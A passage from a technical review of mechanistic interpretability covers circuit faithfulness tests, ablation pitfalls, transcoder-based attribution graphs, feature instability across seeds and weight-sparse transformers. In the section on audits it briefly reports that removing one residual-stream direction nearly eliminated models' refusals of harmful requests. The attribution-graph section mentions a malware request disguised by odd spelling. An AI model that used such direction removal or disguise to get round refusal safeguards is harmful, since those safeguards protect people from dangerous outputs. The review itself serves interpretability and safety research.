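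To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or answer from memory, depending on a cue. In six of these models, ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different components, and the circuit tests also found the difference. This makes the negative result for token frequency credible, but the tests could have missed very small effects or differences inside a single component. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement also found different circuits that worked across bands.

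### Several mechanisms within one task

Rai and colleagues found the opposite problem, in which one circuit combines several mechanisms. They mixed examples of arithmetic with examples of entity binding, where a model must recall which object is in which box. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model with 8 billion parameters, circuits found on the separate tasks and on the mixture had the following faithfulness:

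| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on arithmetic | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| An equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit scored at least as well on each task as the circuit found for that task alone. Of its connections, 28% appeared in both of the separate circuits, 15% only in the arithmetic circuit, 55% only in the entity binding circuit and 2% in neither. It was largely a combination of the two circuits, but its high faithfulness did not show this.

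The same thing could happen within a single task if a model handles some examples differently from others. Rai and colleagues created 32 versions of four tasks, varying the complexity, sentence structure or subject matter. They found a circuit for each version and tested it on other versions of the same task. Of 136 pairs of versions across three models, there were 43 in which each circuit worked on the other version, 86 in which only one did and 7 in which neither did. In one model, for example, the circuit for recalling the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on that version, but only 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object.

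The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the best evidence for separate mechanisms. The one-way pairs are harder to interpret, because one mechanism may include the other, or the two may share some components. Every circuit also contained the same number of connections, the top 5%, so a circuit for an easy version may have left out connections that a harder version needed.

These results are compatible with those of Bayat Makou and colleagues. Rai and colleagues also tested a task much like the copying task, completing repeated sequences, and all nine pairs of versions worked in both directions. Both studies suggest that models copy sequences in much the same way whatever the content, while entity binding seems to depend more on the form of the question.

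Success in both directions does not prove that there is a single mechanism, because two circuits that each contain the same two mechanisms would also pass. The interchange interventions in the copying study help here because they test whether internal activity is interchangeable as well as whether the circuits work. Rai and colleagues propose grouping examples by which connections seem to matter for each one, then searching for each group's circuit. They treat the groups as hypotheses about mechanisms, to be tested by checking whether each group's circuit works on the other groups' examples.

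### What audits of language models certified

He and colleagues, whose criterion for certifying claims appeared earlier, also measured how circuits vary among equally accurate networks. They trained 30 recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to report whether the number of 1s read so far in a sequence was odd or even, and all 30 reached 100% accuracy. They then let each network read the start of one sequence, replaced the activity of some units with their activity from another sequence, and gave the network the ending that both sequences shared. The swap succeeded if the network answered as though it had read the other sequence from the start. They defined circuit size as the smallest number of units for which swaps succeeded more than 90% of the time. Circuits had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

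Six versions of GPT-2 small showed similar variation on the task of choosing the right name. One was OpenAI's original, and the other five shared a training recipe and differed only in their random starting point. All six were at least 98.9% accurate. At a threshold of 90%, the original needed three attention heads and the other five needed two. At 95%, those five needed two or three.

A difference in circuit size can reflect a very small difference in the network. If the best pair of heads succeeds 95.1% of the time in one model and 94.9% in another, a 95% threshold gives the first model a circuit size of two and the second a size of at least three. In one GPT-2 model, circuit size changed from two to three and back during the second half of training, while accuracy stayed between 97.3% and 99.2%.

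For each GPT-2 model, the researchers tested every combination of the 14 most influential heads. At the smallest size where any combination passed the 90% threshold, only one did. Requiring the smallest circuit therefore gave a unique answer here, unlike in the work of Méloux and colleagues. But this result identifies only a set of heads, not what each head computes or how the heads connect.

He and colleagues then audited seven newer language models with 0.4 to 7.6 billion parameters. In each model, they searched for promising sets of heads and made claims about them. Before testing each claim on new prompts, they registered it along with the number of interventions they expected to need. They certified 220 of the 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions per claim. The number of interventions fell within the predicted range for 89% of them.

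Each certified claim has the form "at most k heads suffice at threshold τ". This means that if the researcher replaces the outputs of a particular set of at most k heads at the last token of a prompt with those heads' outputs from a paired prompt, the model prefers the paired prompt's answer with a probability above τ. The claim applies to prompts generated in the same way, and the chance of certifying each false claim is at most 5%. All the certified sets also exceeded their thresholds on a separate sample.

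The certificate does not show that the wiring is unique or that the named heads are needed, and another set of heads may pass the same test. "Suffice" also has a weaker meaning here than in the work of Méloux and colleagues, who ran each circuit with the rest of the network removed. In these audits the rest of the model keeps running. Two heads that pass the test can carry the answer at the last step, but earlier components may have done most of the computation that produced it.

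The researchers also certified 118 claims that no smaller set of heads was enough. In six of the 16 combinations of model and task, the two kinds of claim together gave an exact circuit size. The circuit for recalling a country's capital had two heads in a model with 1.5 billion parameters and three in related models with 0.5 and 3 billion, although all three models were at least 99.9% accurate. Even when the exact size is known, more than one set of that size may work.

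Researchers usually estimate each candidate's success rate on one batch of prompts and report the best candidate, which may have scored highest partly by luck. The formal procedure guards against being misled by this luck. With 100 prompts, the usual practice accepted claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time, and with 2,000 prompts it still did so 16% of the time.

In five of the models, He and colleagues also certified claims about refusing harmful requests. They removed a single direction, meaning one weighted combination of values, from the residual stream. The models had refused between 65% and 91% of harmful requests before the removal, and refused at most 1.4% after it. Adding such a direction made the models refuse at least 94.5% of harmless requests. These results show that the direction controls refusal, but they don't show which components write it or read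 it.

### Compensation and the choice of replacement

Like silencing in a brain, ablation can make an important component look unimportant if another component compensates for it. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite earlier work on such backup behaviour in language models. Suppose component A has an activity of 1, component B has an activity of 1.2 − A, and the output is A + B. The output then responds to ablation as follows:

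| Intervention | A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Ablate A | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Ablate B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ablate both | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ablate A and hold B at 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Ablating A alone has no effect on the output, and ablating B alone has a slight effect, although A normally supplies five-sixths of it. When A is ablated, B compensates within the same run, without any change to the weights. In an AI model, the researcher can prevent this by holding B at its normal value while ablating A, which is rarely possible in a brain. Holding B fixed shows how much A normally contributes, while an ordinary ablation shows whether the model can produce the same output without A.

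Compensation can also make the discovered circuit depend on the order of the search. Suppose an algorithm removes a component whenever doing so lowers the output by no more than 0.3. If it tests A first, it removes A and has to keep B, and the result is reversed if it tests B first.

The result also depends on what replaces the missing activity. Researchers commonly use zero, the component's average activity, or its activity on another prompt. Suppose a component's activity is 11 when the answer is "Anna" and 9 when it is "Tom", each equally often. The next stage subtracts 10 and chooses "Anna" if the result is positive and "Tom" if it is negative. On a prompt whose answer is "Anna", the replacements have these effects:

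| Replacement | Activity | Result after subtracting 10 | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 1 | Anna |
| Zero | 0 | −10 | Tom, very strongly |
| Average | 10 | 0 | No preference |
| Another prompt with the answer "Tom" | 9 | −1 | Tom |
| Another prompt with the answer "Anna" | 11 | 1 | Anna |

Zero is far outside the component's normal range, so setting the activity to zero disturbs the next stage much more than any real prompt would. Even if the component's activity were always 10, and so carried no information about the answer, setting it to zero would still push the model strongly towards "Tom". Swapping in activity from another prompt avoids this problem, but detects only information that differs between the two prompts.

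Bayat Makou and colleagues warn that the choice of replacement can change which circuit a search finds for the same model and task. Among the studies in this section, Méloux and colleagues deleted everything outside the circuit, while Rai and colleagues and He and colleagues used activity from contrasting prompts. A circuit that passes one of these tests may fail another, so researchers who claim that a circuit is sufficient or necessary should state which replacement they used and which prompts it came from.

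## Weights read from a surrogate model of an AI system

A circuit may list the right attention heads and MLP blocks without showing what each one computes. The computation is hard to trace neuron by neuron because language models tend to spread each concept over many neurons. The superposition hypothesis is that they do this because they represent more concepts than they have neurons. Many researchers therefore train a surrogate model whose units are easier to interpret, and read its connections instead of the original model's.

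### From a transcoder to an attribution graph

The surrogate is usually a transcoder, which learns to reproduce the output of an MLP block from the block's input. Its units, called features, typically outnumber the block's neurons, but a penalty during training keeps all but a few of them inactive on any one input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) trained transcoders on language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and used them to trace circuits. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed the method further at Anthropic and applied it to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial one. It has five steps:

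1. *Train the transcoder.* If x is the block's input, the features' activities are a = f(E x) and the reconstructed output is ŷ = D a. The encoder weights E and decoder weights D are fitted, and the curve f sets activities below a threshold to zero. Training minimises the squared difference between ŷ and the true output y, plus the penalty on activity. In Anthropic's version, the cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads from one layer but can contribute to the outputs of that layer and all later ones.
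2. *Put the features in place of the MLP blocks.* The attention heads stay.
3. *Correct the surrogate for one prompt.* Run the original model on the prompt and add whatever the features missed, y − ŷ, to each block's output as a constant error term. Then fix the attention patterns (how strongly each token draws on each earlier one) and the factors that rescale the model's activity at their original values.
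4. *Calculate the connections.* The connection from feature s to feature t is a_s w_ts, the activity of s times the weight from s to t. After step 3, the total input to t is simply the sum of its incoming connections.
5. *Prune.* Keep the features and connections with the most influence on the predicted word. This typically removes about 90% of the nodes at the cost of about 20% of the explained behaviour.

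The result is an attribution graph, which runs from the words of the prompt through the features to the prediction. Each weight w_ts is computed from the fitted decoder weights of s, the signal's path through the original model's attention heads and residual stream, and the fitted encoder weights of t. The calculation does not use the weights of the original model's MLP blocks.

The error terms make the corrected surrogate match the original model exactly on the chosen prompt, so this match is not evidence that the features are right. If a block's output is 5 and the features contribute 4, the error term is 1; if the features contributed −1, the error term would be 6 and the output would still be 5. Without the error terms, Anthropic's largest transcoder for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test used only prompts where the original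 predicted the correct token with a probability below 80%.

Error terms have no incoming connections, so any path traced back to one ends there. For one prompt, whose next word was "telephone", 61% of the influence on the prediction could be traced back to the prompt's words and the rest to error terms. When a request for malware was disguised by odd spelling, nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error terms, and Ameisen and colleagues could not trace why the model refused. Fixing the attention patterns hides other steps. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that the model copied the letter B from the correct option, but not how it had picked out 1945.

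An attribution graph describes a single prompt. Researchers can get weights that hold for every prompt, a kind of connectome of the surrogate, by removing the activity a_s from each connection and keeping only the part that does not depend on attention. But Ameisen and colleagues found that many of the largest weights connect features that were never active together in a sample of about 150 million tokens. A large positive weight between two such features probably never affects the model's behaviour.

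### The right output by the wrong route

A transcoder can reproduce a block's output without computing it in the same way. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note from Anthropic, demonstrates this with a network that replaces each number in a list by its absolute value. It does so with two units per number:

|x_i| = max(0, x_i) + max(0, −x_i).

Most numbers in the training lists were zero, and the rest lay between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on them recovered these units almost exactly. Olah then made 5% of the training examples identical, using the list p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). The transcoder developed an extra feature that responds to p as a whole and outputs p:

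p × max(0, λ(p·x) − b).

Here p·x is the sum of the first three numbers in x, and λ and b are fitted. With λ = 1 and b = 2, for example, the input p gives a sum of 3 and an activity of 1, so the output is correct. The original network uses three active units for this input, but the transcoder needs only one, because its ordinary features for the first three numbers had shifted to stay inactive on p. The sparsity penalty favours this solution because it has fewer active features. Olah found that features for a repeated input appear when the repetition and the penalty are strong enough in combination.

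The two mechanisms give different outputs when the input changes. If the first number falls to 0.5, the original network outputs 0.5, 1 and 1. The memorising feature, with the same λ and b, has an activity of 0.5 and outputs 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. An attribution graph for p would show each output depending on all three inputs, although each output of the original network depends on only one.

Olah's proposed correction uses this difference. The Jacobian, J, is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. For the first three numbers at p, the original network's table has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while the memorising feature fills the table with ones. Olah added a training penalty on the difference between the two tables, and the memorising feature disappeared, but some other features remained slightly distorted. Computing full tables would take too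 much computation for a large model, so the method compares how the outputs respond to random small input changes v, given by J v, which yields the same penalty on average.

Olah describes these results as very preliminary. A transcoder could satisfy the new penalty by developing features that have large weights but are barely active. A perfect match to the real model's Jacobian may not be desirable, because superposition probably adds small entries to it that are unrelated to the concepts in use.

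*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) measured the match in a real model, Google's Gemma 3 4B. On a scale where 1 means the two tables are proportional, a transcoder scored about 0.3. Features that closely copied a single neuron scored the same on their own, while all the other features together scored about 0.05. Superposition may explain some of the shortfall, but that possibility is a weak reason to treat those other features as parts of the model's mechanism.

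Cross-layer transcoders can introduce a further error. Suppose that in the original model A activates B, and B activates C in a later layer. Because a transcoder feature can write to several layers, A may directly drive the outputs of both B and C in the surrogate. The prediction is the same, but the graph wrongly implies that silencing B would leave C unchanged. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports this error in a toy model of Boolean logic with a known circuit, effectively a teacher-student test. The transcoder rewrote chains of several steps as sums of single steps. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge the risk, and describe features for Copenhagen and Denmark that seem to reinforce one another from layer to layer, which the cross-layer graph does not show.

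### Features that depend on the random seed

Researchers can refit a surrogate with a different random seed, which changes its starting weights, and see whether the same features return. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did this for sparse autoencoders, which resemble transcoders but reconstruct the model's activity at one point instead of computing an output from an input. They gave both runs the same data in the same order. Shabalin and Piotrowski repeated the test with transcoders. Both pairs of researchers counted a feature as recurring if a feature in the other run had similar encoder and decoder weights, with a cosine similarity above about 0.7 (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle):

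| Surrogate | Features | Recurring with another seed |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder for Pythia 160M (Paulo and Belrose) | 33,000 | 42% |
| Autoencoder for Llama 3 8B (Paulo and Belrose) | 131,000 | 30% |
| Transcoder for Gemma 3 4B (Shabalin and Piotrowski) | 32,000 | about 30% |
| Transcoder for Gemma 3 4B (Shabalin and Piotrowski) | 1 million | about 2% |

Enlarging the transcoder thirtyfold only raised the number of features that recurred across seeds from 9,800 to 22,000. In the smaller transcoder, more than three-quarters of the recurring features were near-copies of single neurons. In transcoders of this type, many of the features that did not recur stayed close to their random starting weights, so part of the seed dependence comes from the training procedure.

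Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more favourable results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on GPT-2 and compared only the decoder weights, which is a looser test. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Removing the unstable features harmed the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable features. Other kinds of autoencoder were more stable, but the most stable kind reconstructed GPT-2's activity less accurately.

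An unstable feature can still look meaningful. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features recurred, yet automatically written descriptions of the features could still score highly.

These figures are for single features, but a connection needs two. If 30% of features recur, each independently of the others, only 9% of the possible pairs exist in both runs. The weights between features can change as well. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features of different runs, taken together, cover much the same set of directions, so each run may divide the same space differently. Suppose that two features write in the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a later feature reads only the first direction, so its weights from the two are 1 and 0. If another run finds features that write in the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), the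 same later feature has weights of 0.71 and −0.71, and the second graph contains an inhibitory connection that is missing from the first.

Researchers who make a claim about a single connection should therefore report the share of training runs in which that connection appears. Claims about groups of related features are probably safer. Ameisen and colleagues already group related features, but they do it by hand and for a different reason, to make the graphs readable.

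### Perturbing the original model

Ameisen and colleagues recognise that the surrogate may use different mechanisms from the original model, so they test their graphs by perturbation. They change a feature's activity, use the decoder weights to convert the change into MLP outputs, and insert these outputs into the original model. They then check whether later features and the model's prediction respond as the graph implies.

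In one test, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to add 36 and 59. The graph contained one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Reversing the activity of the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9 in the last place and kept the tens digit. By the same logic, reversing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

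For a broader test, they ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts. The graphs' estimates of one feature's influence on another had an average rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. This is good evidence that the graphs usually identify which features strongly affect each other. The comparison ignored signs, so it did not test whether the graphs distinguish excitation from inhibition.

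They also applied the same perturbations to the corrected surrogate and to the original model. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the squared error was already about 0.4 times the squared size of the effect. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. A graph's short paths are therefore more trustworthy than its long ones.

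Interventions barely test the direct connections in a graph. If A connects directly to B, inserting A's decoder weights into the model changes B by an amount that follows from the same fixed weights used to draw the connection. Ameisen and colleagues point out that this result is nearly certain in advance when the attention patterns are held fixed. The informative test is whether the change in B then alters C and the prediction.

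The experiments on individual graphs were also lenient in other ways. The researchers usually perturbed groups of features, tried several layers and reported the one with the largest effect. To change the prediction, they often had to push a feature to a negative multiple of its normal activity instead of switching it off. They suspect the features capture only part of each mechanism. The test also cannot show that the features are the model's own units, since a surrogate trained from another seed might divide the same activity differently and pass equally well.

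### Working with the original weights

Some of these problems disappear if researchers can interpret the original weights. Ameisen and colleagues found that a model's own neurons did clearly worse than transcoders on all their measures. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in each MLP block and treated a neuron's positive and negative activity as separate features. They also got poor results at first, but after they added a linear correction to each block's output, the neurons reproduced the model's predictions better than transcoders did. The neurons still reconstructed the blocks' outputs less accurately and were much worse at representing specific two-word phrases. Because the correction is fitted, this method still relies partly on surrogate weights.

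Parameter decomposition is more ambitious. It splits the weight matrix W into components that add up to W, and looks for components that each do one job. The excitatory two-unit network from earlier can be written as

[[0.5, 0.4], [0.4, 0.5]] = [[0.45, 0.45], [0.45, 0.45]] + [[0.05, −0.05], [−0.05, 0.05]].

When both units are equally active, the last component contributes nothing, and when their activities are equal and opposite, the other component contributes nothing. In either case, a single component explains what the network does. The components add up to the real weights, so no error term is needed.

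However, the sum alone does not determine the components. If only one unit were active at a time, it would be better to split W into its two columns, which also add up to W. A method therefore needs a further rule, such as using as few components as possible on each input, and the components it finds depend on that rule and on the inputs. It can also require a lot of computing resources, because each component may contain as many numbers as W.

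Results so far are limited. In 2025 Ameisen and colleagues listed decompositions of this kind among methods with initial success at small scale. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) still treats dividing an ordinary model's parameters into interpretable parts as an unsolved problem.

### Models trained with sparse weights

Another option is to train a model whose weights are readable from the start. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this with small models trained on Python code in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, until only about one weight in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. They then searched for the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple tasks, replacing the activity of everything outside the circuit with its average.

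These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary dense model that predicted code equally well. The circuit for closing a string with the right quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another registers whether it is single or double, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the string. Ablating the circuits severely impaired performance on the tasks, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* found that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights in such models can be interpreted individually, which is not true of dense models.

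The main drawback of sparser weights is that they make a model of a given size worse at prediction. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues have not managed to keep circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They call sparse models extremely inefficient to train and run, and think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. Interpretation is also slow, taking a researcher about a day for each of the three circuits they studied closely.

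A circuit found in a sparse model describes that model, and a dense model may perform the same task differently. To connect a sparse model to a dense one, Gao and colleagues train it together with "bridges", fitted maps that translate between the two models' activity before every attention and MLP block. They also train for runs that switch from one model to the other partway through to produce the dense model's predictions. This is stricter than matching only final outputs, but it makes the sparse model a surrogate for the dense one, so its circuits must be tested by perturbing the dense model, just as attribution graphs must be tested in the model they describe. Gao and colleagues describe their results with bridges as preliminary.

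The researchers have also found one direct sign that a sparse circuit can be informative about dense models. To decide whether a list in Python is nested, their sparse model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens and compares the result with a threshold. Two brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 40 give only 0.05, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. The sparse model did fail on long lists, and so did dense models of similar ability. The researchers had used the circuit to predict a weakness that they had not looked for in dense models. But any mechanism whose signal fades as the list grows would fail in the same way. To show that a dense model also takes an average, researchers would have to find the heads that compute it and change their output.
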